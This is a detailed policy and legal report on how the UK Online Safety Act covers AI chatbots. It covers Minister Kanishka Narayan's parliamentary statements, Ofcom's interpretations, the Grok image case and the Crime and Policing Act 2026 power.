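# Kanishka Narayan on AI chatbots and the Online Safety Act

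## Narayan's role and how the Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot

Kanishka Narayan, the MP for Vale of Glamorgan since July 2024, was the UK's junior minister for AI and online safety from 7 September 2025 to 20 July 2026. In that post he had to explain how the Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots. The Act, a 2023 UK law, requires certain online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. A recurring question was whether it covers a chatbot that talks to one person.

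The Online Safety Act covers some chatbots. Parliament wrote it mainly for services that carry material between users or search the web, so whether it covers a chatbot depends on the chatbot's features. A model-only chatbot, which has no live web search and no sharing between users, falls outside the Act unless it can produce pornography.

### The two posts

Narayan's first post was in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government's page for the post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, lists six responsibilities: AI Opportunities, the AI Security Institute, the Intellectual Property Office, semiconductors, "Tech for Growth" and online safety. Dharampal-Hornby and Pratty (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan named UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* that some people thought this was too much for one junior minister.

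On 20 July 2026 Narayan became Minister of State (Minister for Artificial Intelligence), a post shared between the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, also gave him a seat at cabinet meetings. His official profile, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists his responsibilities in each department, and online safety is not among them. His responsibilities in the business department include AI policy, data infrastructure, semiconductors and robotics. Those in the Cabinet Office include AI strategy, the AI Security Institute and the use of AI in the public sector.

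Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in the same reshuffle. According to the government's fact sheet of 22 July 2026, *Machinery of Government changes*, online safety went to an expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Mann (2026) reported in *CMS dept regains digital brief; Nandy stays put* that Lisa Nandy stayed on there as Secretary of State, with Ian Murray as a minister of state. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary and Narayan's superior, lost her job. After 20 July 2026, Narayan therefore no longer speaks about chatbots as the minister responsible for online safety. Ofcom, the independent regulator, enforces the Act, and Narayan was not responsible for enforcement in either post.

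### Which services the Act regulates, and what they must do

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates three kinds of service. A user-to-user service lets users encounter content that other users have shared or generated. Under section 3, a service qualifies if it has a function for sharing content, even if nobody uses that function or it is only a small part of the service. A search service lets users search more than one website or database, as section 229 requires. The third kind is a service whose own provider publishes or displays pornography.

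The Act applies to providers anywhere in the world if their service has a significant number of UK users or treats the UK as a target market. User-to-user and search services are also covered if they pose a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK. Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* estimates that the Act is likely to cover over 100,000 services. It also lists exemptions, including email, text messages and internal business tools, so the Act would not normally cover an assistant that a company runs only for its own staff.

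User-to-user and search services have two main sets of duties. The illegal content duties require providers to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter content amounting to a criminal offence. For offences Parliament marked as priorities, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, user-to-user providers must take proportionate measures to stop people encountering the content, and must remove it quickly once they know about it. These duties took effect in March 2025.

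The other set concerns content that is legal but harmful to children. Services that children are likely to use must protect them from the kinds of such content defined in the Act. The most serious category, which section 61 calls "primary priority content", is pornography and content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. User-to-user providers must have systems, including "highly effective" age checks, to keep children of any age away from it. Those duties began on 25 July 2025.

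A pornography publisher that is neither a user-to-user nor a search service has far fewer duties. Under section 81, in force since 17 January 2025, it must use highly effective age checks so that children cannot normally see the material, keep a written record of how it does so, and publish a summary.

Ofcom judges whether a provider has taken appropriate steps; it does not order the removal of particular posts. When it investigates, it first gathers evidence and can legally require information. If it finds evidence of a breach, it issues a provisional decision and considers the company's reply before making a final one. It can require changes and fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. If a very serious breach continues, it can ask a court to make payment firms or advertisers withdraw, or to make internet providers block the site.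 By 12 January 2026, Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms under the Act and issued six fines, including one against an AI "nudification" site that lacked robust age checks.

### Ofcom's reading

None of the Act's definitions was written chiefly with chatbots in mind, so much depends on how the regulator, Ofcom, interprets them. Ofcom first set out its view on 8 November 2024 in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). Two incidents prompted the letter. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and users of a chatbot platform had created "virtual clones" of real people and of dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

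The letter describes how a chatbot comes under the Act. A site is a user-to-user service if people can share the chatbot's output with other users, if several people can talk to the chatbot in a group chat, or if users can build their own chatbots and make them available to others. A tool that brings in live results from more than one website or database is a search service. Tools that can generate pornographic material must have age checks.

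Thirteen months later, on 18 December 2025, Ofcom published an explainer, *AI chatbots and online regulation*, which gives three conditions under which a chatbot is not regulated: it lets people interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it replies, and it cannot generate pornographic content. All three must hold, so a web search function alone is enough to make a chatbot subject to regulation.

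Mainstream chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity have been able to search the web for some time, as the legal academic Rei-Anderson (2026) points out in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, so that gap may be small. Most of the difficulty arises because a regulated service can still produce a great deal of unregulated content. In a statement of 3 February 2026, Ofcom explained that the illegal content duties and the children's duties apply to AI output only if it is "user-generated" or "search content", meaning content that people encounter in or via search results.

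### One reply from four chatbots

If a 14-year-old asks a chatbot how to starve herself and it gives her a plan, the plan is primary priority content under the Online Safety Act because it contains instructions for an eating disorder. Whether the provider has a duty to keep the plan from her depends on where she typed the question.

A social network with a built-in chatbot is a user-to-user service whatever the chatbot does. If a user questions the chatbot in a group chat, or posts its reply afterwards, other users can see the reply and the law treats it like any other post. It is less clear whether the law covers a reply that stays in the user's private window. In the body of its February statement, Ofcom treats AI images as covered if they "can be shared with other users of the chatbot", but in a note it describes user-generated content as content "shared by users with each other" and excludes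 one-to-one exchanges. A private reply that the user could share but hasn't fits only the first wording. Section 55, which defines user-generated content, covers material that another user "may" encounter, and this could support either view.

If she uses a chatbot that searches the live web, she is on a search service. In Ofcom's reading, a plan that the chatbot draws from several websites would be search content, and the children's duties would apply to it. A plan that it composes from its model, without searching, would not be search content. Two replies in one conversation can therefore have a different legal status, and the girl would have no obvious way to tell them apart. Rei-Anderson doubts that even the retrieved material is clearly covered, because the Act defines search results as content presented in response to a search request "made by the user". In a chatbot, the software often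 runs the search.

Ofcom's position is firmest, but also most open to challenge, on sites where users publish their own characters. In its 2024 letter, Ofcom treats anything such a character writes as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson calls this questionable because user-generated content must be content that another user may encounter, and only one person sees a private chat with a bot. Section 55 of the Act offers a possible answer. It counts a bot as a user if the bot's functions include interacting with user-generated content and neither the provider nor anyone acting for the provider controls it. If the character is a user, the person reading its reply is "another user", and the definition is met. This argument is weakest on the question of control. A member of the public wrote the character, but the site may well supply the model that generates its replies, so a provider facing a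 fine could argue that it controls the bot. Ofcom's reading seems the better one, since the bot provision would otherwise have little effect on these sites, but a challenge could still succeed.

The model-only chatbot is the clearest case. Nobody else can see the reply and the chatbot has not searched anything, so neither the illegal content duties nor the children's duties apply, and the provider has no duty to the girl under the Act over the starvation plan.

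Pornography is the exception. Section 79 expressly covers pornographic content that an automated tool generates in response to a user's prompt, even if only that user sees it and however briefly. It excludes content that consists only of text. A model-only chatbot that produces explicit images must therefore check users' ages, but this part of the Act does not require age checks for one that conducts explicit written role-play with a child.

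Rei-Anderson thinks the word "loophole" understates the problem. The Act is meant to make platforms limit the spread of bad material, and under its risk assessment duties providers must consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread. This is sensible for a social network but has little bearing on a chatbot reply that reaches and harms only one person.

### Grok on X and Grok on its own

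The same distinction arose in a real case in early 2026 involving Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use Grok through its account on the social network X or as a standalone service. At the start of January, reports spread that people were using the account on X to create and share undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, set a deadline of 9 January for an explanation, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X is a user-to-user service and the images were circulating among its users, so both the illegal content duties and the children's duties were relevant. X said within days that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but continued its investigation.

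Ofcom had also questioned xAI about the standalone Grok service, but on 3 February it announced that it could not investigate that service's creation of illegal images because of the way the Act relates to chatbots. An image that a chatbot makes for one user, without searching the internet, is neither user-generated content nor search content. Ofcom added that any change to its powers was a matter for government and Parliament. Later in 2026, Parliament created a power to extend the Act.

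That left the rules on pornography, and on 3 February Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI's compliance with the age-check requirements. It had already shown that it would use such rules against AI companies. On 15 January it announced an investigation of Novi Ltd over age checks on its generative AI service Joi.com, according to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. Age checks keep children from seeing pornography, but they don't protect women whose photographs are altered to make them appear naked.

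Other laws cover some of this conduct. Possessing intimate images of children was already a crime, whether or not AI had made them, as was sharing an intimate image of anyone without their consent. From 6 February 2026 it also became illegal to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one to be created. These offences concern the people who make and share the images. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It covers whether personal data was handled lawfully in Grok's development and use, and whether Grok had adequate safeguards.

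Ofcom has since narrowed its case against X. In a 14 October 2026 update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), Ofcom reported that a flaw in X's age checks had, in certain circumstances, let accounts open age-gated pornography without proof that the user was an adult. The flaw was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the children's duties, without making findings on them, to concentrate on the illegal content duties. It was still gathering evidence and had not reached a provisional decision. It aimed to publish a further update before the end of the year, and in early December 2026 it still listed the case as open.

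## What Narayan said the Act covers

Before Narayan took office in September 2025, MPs had heard two accounts of how the Online Safety Act treats generative AI. On 29 April 2025 Mark Bunting of Ofcom gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which scrutinised Narayan's department. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Bunting said the Act treats illegal or harmful content the same whether or not AI made it. But he said the legal position of chatbots was "not entirely clear", and that merely chatting with one was "probably not a form of interaction captured by the Act". The committee's chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, suggested that this left a large gap, and Bunting agreed.

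In a July 2025 report quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026), the committee called the Act "already out of date" on generative AI. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) dates the government's reply to 17 October. Briefly's *Government risks further harm if it fails to act on viral misinformation* reports that ministers insisted the Act already covered AI-generated content. That is true of an AI image on a social network, but it doesn't settle whether the Act covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

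### The exchanges of November 2025

Narayan answered a question about chatbots in the Commons on 12 November 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025) reproduces the exchange from the official record. Bob Blackman, a Conservative, said that chatbots were prompting young people to harm or kill themselves. Narayan replied, "Some chatbots, including live search and user-to-user engagement, are in scope". He added that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, had commissioned work on any gaps in the law.

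Onwurah told him that her committee had heard "conflicting evidence from Ministers and Ofcom", and asked in what circumstances the Act covers a chatbot's advice. He named the same two features and promised to report the findings of the commissioned work to the House, but did not address the conflict. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, then said that Ofcom's categories leave out one-to-one chat, where some of the most acute harms occur. She asked him to work with Ofcom on classification, and he agreed.

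Collins had slightly overstated the gap, because a one-to-one chatbot that searches the live web is a search service. Narayan made that point six days later, on 18 November, in a committee debate on adding cyber-flashing and encouraging self-harm to the Act's priority offences. He described this as "extensive coverage of chatbots" but said there "may be further gaps" (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Online Safety Act 2023 (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, 2025).

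Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, asked Narayan whether it worried him that he could not say if the Act completely covered large language models, the software that generates a chatbot's replies. Narayan answered that there was "no lack of clarity". He said that a provider whose service has user-to-user engagement or live search knows it is in scope, and that the open question was whether language models with neither feature "pose a particular risk".

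So he treated what the law covered as settled and wanted to investigate the danger from what it didn't cover. He was right about the main categories, and his account matched the letter Ofcom had published a year earlier. But "no lack of clarity" was too strong. Ofcom's own witness had called the position unclear seven months before, and a site where members of the public publish their own chatbot characters can still plausibly dispute who controls them.

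He also called live search "the primary basis in respect of many LLMs", which is wrong as a description of the technology. A language model composes replies from what it learned in training, and search is an extra tool that some products give it. He may have meant only that many popular chatbots have that tool, but they don't necessarily use it for every reply.

### What the department put in writing

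The written answers in Narayan's name state the department's position, and they used much the same wording each time. On 21 November 2025 the department answered an MP who had asked whether Ofcom had satisfied itself that AI search services had adequate systems for reports and complaints. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was that the Act regulates AI services that let users share content or that search live websites. The department also listed those services' duties and referred the MP to Ofcom's website for enforcement action, but did not say whether Ofcom had checked the complaints systems.

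The most direct question came from a peer in the Lords, who asked how the Act applies to conversations with a chatbot "where an online search has not been conducted". Baroness Lloyd of Effra, another minister in the department, answered on 25 November. Her reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025), described chatbots that do search and those that let users share content, but didn't mention the conversations the peer had asked about. She said the department was examining what gaps there were, "if any".

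The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025) records Kendall's answer on 3 December. She had asked officials whether all AI chatbots were covered by the Act, and told MPs, "My understanding from their work is that they are not." She was looking at how to cover the rest and would legislate if necessary. This was essentially what Narayan had promised to report to the House, but Kendall told a select committee in a few sentences and did not say which chatbots the Act left out.

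On the day Kendall spoke, an MP asked the department what proportion of chatbots in the UK use search, and whether their users were adequately protected from harmful content. The reply of 8 December, on Parallel Parliament, gave no figure. It repeated the formula and said Kendall had confirmed that the government was "considering how AI chatbots interact with the Act". This was weaker than her own statement because it left out her finding that the Act does not cover all chatbots.

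The MP asked again on 10 December, this time also requesting the characteristics of chatbots that search. Five days later the department replied, again without a figure, that it "continues to assess the prevalence and nature of chatbot services", according to Parallel Parliament. Ministers were relying on search to show that the Act already covered most of the problem. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that on 4 November another minister had told the Lords that "AI chatbots are in scope" and that what counted was their searching the live internet. Without an estimate of how many chatbots search, or how often, nobody could judge how reassuring that was.

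The department took its legal view from Ofcom's 2024 letter, which it cited in its answer of 22 December. An MP had asked about its discussions with Ofcom and whether it planned to review the classification of chatbots as search services. The department said the government would "further consider the role of chatbots", but did not say whether it would review the classification (Parallel Parliament).

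The government's position changed little in January 2026. An MP had asked how many meetings Kendall had held on chatbots' risks to children. The answer given in Narayan's name on 6 January, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contained no number. It read, "I have already asked officials to investigate how the Act covers AI chatbots", a month after Kendall had announced what officials had found. On 23 January the government was still "exploring" the matter, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026).

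Kendall had meanwhile made this point in a letter to Onwurah's committee during the controversy over the Grok images. In a UK Parliament transcript, the committee's chair welcomes the government's intention to act on gaps "such as the fact that not all chatbots are covered". The six written answers in Narayan's name from November to January were less explicit. They identified the chatbots the Act covered, and MPs had to infer that others were excluded.

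### A chatbot that searches for some replies

The department made its broadest claim in the answer of 15 December. It said that chatbots with search capabilities are designed to generate responses by "actively searching the live web", and concluded that this functionality brings them under the Act's duties as search services.

That is sound for the service as a whole. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* explains that a search service need only include a search engine. A chatbot with a search tool therefore qualifies even if most of its replies never use the tool. This is an improvement on its provider having no duties.

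The 15 December answer left out Ofcom's distinction between replies that draw on a search and replies that the model composes by itself. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a crisis centre's opening hours, and it searches for them. She then spends two hours telling it how she feels, and it replies without searching. The search duties probably cover only the first reply, but a reader of the answer would conclude that the Act protected her throughout the conversation.

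The unprotected exchanges may well be the riskier ones. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026), a February briefing from the suicide-prevention charity, warns that a chatbot's safeguards can weaken during long interactions and notes that some exchanges with ChatGPT involve no search. Replying to someone's account of their feelings seldom requires looking anything up, so conversations about feelings probably involve fewer searches than most, though the department published no figures that would settle this. The MP asked for a count of chatbots able to search, which would have overstated the protection. The share of replies that involve a search would be more useful.

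The provider decides when its chatbot searches, so it also has an incentive to have the model answer sensitive questions without searching, which could reduce the amount of search content it is responsible for. That could make the product worse, since a live search might bring up a helpline or an NHS page.

### Regulating AI where people use it

Narayan set out his general view of AI regulation on 10 December 2025 in a Westminster Hall debate (held outside the main Commons chamber, with no vote on the topic). He argued that AI is general-purpose and its risks depend on the application, so "the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025). He listed laws that already work this way. Data protection and equality law apply when software helps decide who gets a job or a loan, competition law applies to algorithms that fix prices, and the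 Online Safety Act applies to harmful content online.

Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, had made a similar case earlier in the debate, saying that regulating AI as a technology was like regulating the wheel rather than the car (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and equality lawyer, was less convinced that existing law would be enough. She knew of no UK case on the kind of algorithmic bias she had described. Narayan offered to look at any gap she identified in equality law.

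He defended the same approach before the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026. The uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), records him saying that a developer has the same legal responsibilities whether it uses AI or an older statistical method. Baroness Chakrabarti objected that Britain has no system of prior approval for AI, as it has for medicines, and asked which regulators could block a dangerous system. Narayan named one area, the legal conditions on fully automated decisions. Elsewhere, he said, regulators mostly check compliance after release, while the government's AI Security Institute works with large developers to test models beforehand. He thought AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet" than to a medicine.

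There is a good case for this as a general policy. A bank's credit model and a hospital's scan reader pose different risks, which banking and hospital regulators understand better than a single AI regulator would. Narayan also accepted exceptions. He told both audiences about new criminal liability that applies to AI models themselves if they can produce child sexual abuse material.

His argument does not fit chatbots well, though, because the Online Safety Act does not really regulate them by use. A child who asks a chatbot for advice on self-harm is using it in the same way whether or not it searches the web, yet the Act treats the two cases differently. The point-of-use principle is therefore a reason to cover model-only chatbots too.

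By February Narayan accepted that there was a gap in the current regulation of AI, answering "Yes" when Chakrabarti asked whether he saw one. He said the Act does not cover chatbots that involve neither user-to-user engagement nor live search. He then played the gap down, saying that much of the risk was already in scope but there was a "theoretical possibility that there would be some gaps", and that ministers had therefore sought powers to close them.

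Narayan's word "theoretical" was already hard to defend by that date. Three weeks earlier, Ofcom had announced that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service over the creation of illegal images, for this same reason. The committee's chair, Lord Alton, replied that the gaps included the tragedies of people who had consulted AI about suicide. Narayan called those cases "absolutely horrific". Later in the session he told Onwurah, who attended as a guest, that his department had looked for gaps "correlated to real-world risk" and had found one, which fits the Grok case much better than his earlier phrase.

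### Whose job it was to find the gaps

In the December debate, Narayan had also asked MPs to write to him through the usual channels if they had a view on where there were "exceptions or spaces" in the Act on chatbots "that correlate with risk". Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, tried to intervene at that moment. Narayan had about two minutes left and said he would continue the conversation with her outside. Hersey (2025), in *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps*, reported the request the same day.

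MPs had been describing the main gap to him for a month. In that debate Darlington had cited chatbot cases from the Molly Rose Foundation, an online safety charity, and said that current legislation did not cover all of them. Collins had argued that the Act does not cover emotional dependency on chatbots. This is a different kind of gap because it concerns the relationship rather than any single piece of content. Anneliese Dodds, also Labour, had complained of "a lot of confusion" and asked for a timeline. A week earlier Kendall had said that officials had already found chatbots that the Act did not cover.

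An open invitation can still be useful, because constituents bring MPs cases that officials never see. But MPs are badly placed to establish what the law misses, because whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on how the product works, and usually they have to guess at what its provider knows. In November, Spencer had put the responsibility on the government, arguing that its uncertainty left both the regulator and the companies in an "invidious position".

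The Samaritans welcomed Kendall's statement of 3 December, but wanted the government to urgently publish which chatbot models the Act does not cover, and why. The charity noted that smaller and character-based services may have no search function. Such a list would need to be revised often, since an update can add or remove a chatbot's web search. A dated list of the most widely used services would still have given parents and schools more information than the formula in the written answers.

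Narayan's evidence of 25 February described the type of chatbot outside the Act, much as Ofcom had done in its December explainer, but named no products. Onwurah also pressed him that day on a regulatory gap analysis for AI, which her committee's predecessor had requested in 2023. He replied that he had not seen "a single look that says, 'Where are the gaps on AI?'" He said his department worked harm by harm, through reviews of its existing rules and contact with the public and civil society groups. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their own rules, but offered to write to her about it.

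Two months later, her committee was still raising the issue. In a letter to Kendall and Narayan of 29 April 2026, *Consultation on "Growing up in the online world"* (2026), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that gaps in the Act for chatbots using closed databases "must be identified and filled". It also wanted any new age restriction or similar measure to apply to every service on which users can "directly interact with a person or an AI", which would include chatbots whether or not they use live search. A UK Parliament (2026) record shows that on 5 June the department still wrote that the Act requires "some AI chatbots" to protect their users, though by then it had powers to bring the others under the Act.

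## The power to bring unregulated chatbots under the Act

On 15 February 2026, ten days before Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that gaps in the law were a "theoretical possibility", his government promised to close one. The UK government's press release *PM* said ministers would "shut a legal loophole and force all AI chatbot providers to abide by" the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties. It quoted Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and Liz Kendall, but not Narayan. Its notes to editors described a more limited step, an amendment "to allow the government to require" the remaining chatbots to protect users from illegal content. Over the next few months, some ministers spoke as if gaining the power to force companies to act later were the same as forcing them to act.

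The clearest admission about the existing law came on 2 March, when Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, told a Conservative frontbencher that the Act "currently has an uneven application to generative AI services" and that model-only services "remain unregulated". Narayan did not sign the letter, which was plainer than the written answers in his name that winter.

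Ministers added their amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, a wide-ranging Home Office measure that also covered subjects such as knife crime and fly-tipping. The bill became law on 29 April 2026.

### What ministers can now do

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. This delegated power lets ministers change the law by regulations, without a new Act. It belongs to "the Secretary of State", which in British statutes means any minister of that rank. So Narayan, as a junior minister, did not hold the power in his own right, and the abolition of his department in July did not affect it.

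The power covers any "AI service", which section 216A defines as an internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of the service. The definition does not depend on sharing between users or live search, the two features that decide whether the current duties apply. It therefore includes the model-only chatbot and the standalone Grok service that Ofcom could not investigate over illegal images, as well as image generators and much ordinary software with a writing assistant. Regulations can exempt kinds of service or set thresholds, so the February announcement's pledge to cover "all" chatbots was a promise about future regulations. Regulations can also cover services run from abroad that have links to the UK.

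Ministers can use the power to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. The second purpose matters because a chatbot can help with a crime without producing anything illegal, for example by writing a polite letter that a fraudster then sends while posing as a bank.

For these purposes, regulations can give AI services illegal content duties identical or similar to those of social networks and search engines. Providers would have to assess the risks, reduce them, and let users report content and complain. Regulations can also require providers to report child sexual abuse material and pay fees to Ofcom, and can give Ofcom power to demand information and impose fines. They can also make chatbot providers apply to all illegal content a duty that social networks have only for priority offences.

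Ministers may also amend any provision of the Online Safety Act that mentions a bot or an automated tool. They could use this power to settle whether a character written by a member of the public counts as a user, since Ofcom's reading is open to challenge. They will probably also need to deal with intent, because some offences, such as encouraging suicide, depend on what a person intended. It is hard to say what a chatbot intended, or whose intention should count instead.

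Both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft of any regulations, which they can reject but not amend. On 16 April the Home Office minister Lord Hanson promised to show drafts beforehand to select committees, opposition spokespeople and the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

Section 216A does not oblige ministers to make regulations. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), which accompanied the amendment, calls the power "discretionary" and says ministers would use it after consulting, "if the evidence supports this course of action". Section 249 of the new Act requires only a progress report by 31 December 2026, unless ministers have laid draft regulations before Parliament by then.

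### Narayan's account and Kendall's

Narayan's department described the amendment in a written answer of 25 March, available on Parallel Parliament. An MP had asked what discussions Kendall had held with Ofcom and the data protection regulator about protections on generative AI and chatbots. The department identified no particular discussion, but said that the Act covered some chatbots and that the government was "determined to close loopholes and has tabled an amendment". This was accurate but slightly out of date, because the Lords had passed that amendment a week earlier. The department did not mention that the Lords had also passed a much tougher scheme that evening, against the government's wishes.

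Narayan next addressed the power in the Commons on 20 May, three weeks after the bill became law. An MP had asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, given warnings that advanced AI could threaten human existence. Westminster Brief records Narayan's reply that the Crime and Policing Act had given ministers powers "that allow us to bring unregulated chatbots into the scope of that Act", where its rules on illegal content would apply to them. He correctly described this as something ministers may do, but he named the wrong Act, since the rules are in the Online Safety Act. The power also has little to do with the danger the MP had raised.

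Earlier in the same session, Kendall had gone further. When Monica Harding, a Liberal Democrat MP, called the government weak on online safety, Kendall answered that she had "already made it a requirement in law" for chatbots to protect users from illegal content, according to Parallel Parliament.

That was wrong. Some chatbots already had such duties, but under the 2023 Act, which an earlier government passed. Kendall had obtained a power to cover model-only chatbots but had not yet used it. Two weeks later, the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) still described the loophole as current and said the new Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services.

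Before a model-only chatbot has any illegal content duties, ministers must decide which services to cover and with what duties, draft the regulations, win a vote in each House and bring them into force. Ofcom may then need to write guidance or a code of practice. Until the regulations take effect, Ofcom cannot demand a risk assessment from the provider or fine it for illegal replies. A parent who heard Kendall that day would have believed these protections already existed.

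In its written answer of 5 June, published by UK Parliament, the department gave an account somewhere between the other two. It named the right law this time, and said the government was "strengthening these protections using powers in the Crime and Policing Act". The present tense is defensible if officials were preparing regulations. But a quick reader could easily have thought that users of model-only chatbots already had stronger protection under the Online Safety Act, and by that date they did not.

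### Why the power stops at illegal content

The two purposes in section 216A both concern crime, so ministers cannot use this power to make a provider keep legal but harmful replies from children. The power would not protect the 14-year-old who asks a model-only chatbot how to starve herself, unless the reply amounted to a crime such as encouraging serious self-harm.

Part of the reason is procedural. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) quotes Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex and adviser to the Online Safety Act Network, who explained that an amendment has to fit the subject of the bill that carries it. This bill was about crime, but the problems with chatbots are wider and include addiction and mental health, so, she said, "you end up with a partial solution".

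Ministers also chose to use a power when they could have brought forward a bill about chatbots, where the only obstacle was the time it would have taken. The February announcement promised only the illegal content duties for chatbots. It left restrictions on children's use to a consultation, with a separate power in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act to carry out the results.

### Baroness Kidron's alternative

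Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online, wanted criminal offences instead. Her amendments, which Labour and Liberal Democrat peers co-signed, appear in full in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*. They would have made it a crime to create or supply an AI chatbot that produces illegal content. For users under 18, the crime would also have covered legal content harmful to children, chatbots likely to mislead a child into thinking they were human, and designs that coercively prolong a child's use. A provider that failed to assess or reduce the risks would also have committed an offence. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison, and directors who consented to an offence would also have been liable.

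The amendments also set out what a responsible provider should do. A chatbot asked about suicide would refer the user to the Samaritans or a similar service. Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner in ongoing conversation, would have to limit emotional intimacy and encourage human contact from time to time. Someone facing serious harm from a chatbot could ask a court to order the provider to act. This scheme would have covered the starvation plan.

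The drafting was rough for criminal law, though. Users can coax almost any language model into producing something prohibited, so most providers would sooner or later have met the basic definition of the offence. They would then have had to prove a defence, for example that they had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and given users a way to report content. The phrase "content that is detrimental to equality of treatment" is a vague basis for a prison sentence. One clause was evidently meant to stop companion chatbots from using language suggesting that the relationship should exclude others, but as drafted it required them to use such language. Kidron told peers she was willing to work with both sides of the House to improve the text.

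In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* for 18 March, she objected that the government's power did not define a chatbot, dealt "only with 'illegal' harms" and offered nothing to a parent whose child was in trouble. Ofcom has no duty to take up individual complaints, and the police do not treat a chatbot as a person they can pursue. She also reported that officials meant to narrow the definition later and could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search.

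She was right about the definition, about legal harms and about redress, because the duties that ministers can impose let users complain to the provider but give them no route to Ofcom. Her case on enforcement was weaker. She said the amendment had nothing on the subject, but section 216A expressly allows ministers to give Ofcom its usual enforcement powers over AI services, including fines. Her real complaint was that Ofcom used those powers too little. She told peers that the regime had so far produced only one fine, of £55,000, which does not match Ofcom's count of six fines by mid-January.

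The Lords backed Kidron by 203 votes to 148 that evening and later passed the government's power as well, by 83 to 64, with Kidron voting against it, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The bill therefore went back to the Commons with two competing approaches to the same problem.

Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, gave the government's reply there on 14 April. She argued, according to Hansard, that regulation was "a more effective and proportionate tool than the criminal law" and would apply to companies abroad. She added that Kidron's amendments would miss image generators and AI toys, which the government's approach would cover. Her point about image generators is fair, since Kidron's definition required a system that mimics a human or holds human-like conversations, but a talking toy seems to fit that definition. Jones also said that chatbots such as Grok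 "will have to proactively remove" illegal intimate images, treating the power as a duty, as Kendall did five weeks later.

The government's best argument was about foreign companies. Kidron's amendments would have let Ofcom ask a court to disrupt a chatbot's business in the UK, but only if the provider committed the offence in running a service the Act already regulates. If an overseas company offered a model-only chatbot, the only option left would have been prosecution, which would have been hard to bring.

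Dame Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative, told Jones that nobody waits for a plane to crash before thinking about its safety features. She wanted companies to design out harm, including addictive and manipulative features, before release. Jones agreed with the aim and said the difficulty was "what we do and how we do it". The progress report Jones conceded gave Parliament a date for an update but did nothing about addictive design.

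Kidron told the Lords on 16 April that Narayan and Hanson had met her the night before, but had agreed to do so only after laying their amendment. She said that throughout the bill she had "been met with process, not action" (Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). She asked peers to insist on her proposed offences and lost by 115 votes to 121, according to UK Parliament. All but four of the 121 peers who voted against her were Labour.

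### Whether a chatbot offence survived

Some lawyers have told clients that the offence became law. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists "a new criminal offence for developing or making available AI chatbots" that generate certain content, and the law firm Wiggin reads the Act the same way. On 11 June, six weeks after the bill became law, RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) still treated the offence as a proposal awaiting the Commons.

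All three are mistaken. An amendment enters an Act only if both Houses agree to it. The Commons rejected Kidron's offences and the Lords declined to insist on them, so they did not become law. The progress report that the Commons offered in their place is now section 249. The firms may have worked from the bill as it left the Lords in March, when it contained both schemes. At that point, the House of Commons Library (2026) listed the power among the government's amendments and the offences among those the government had not proposed.

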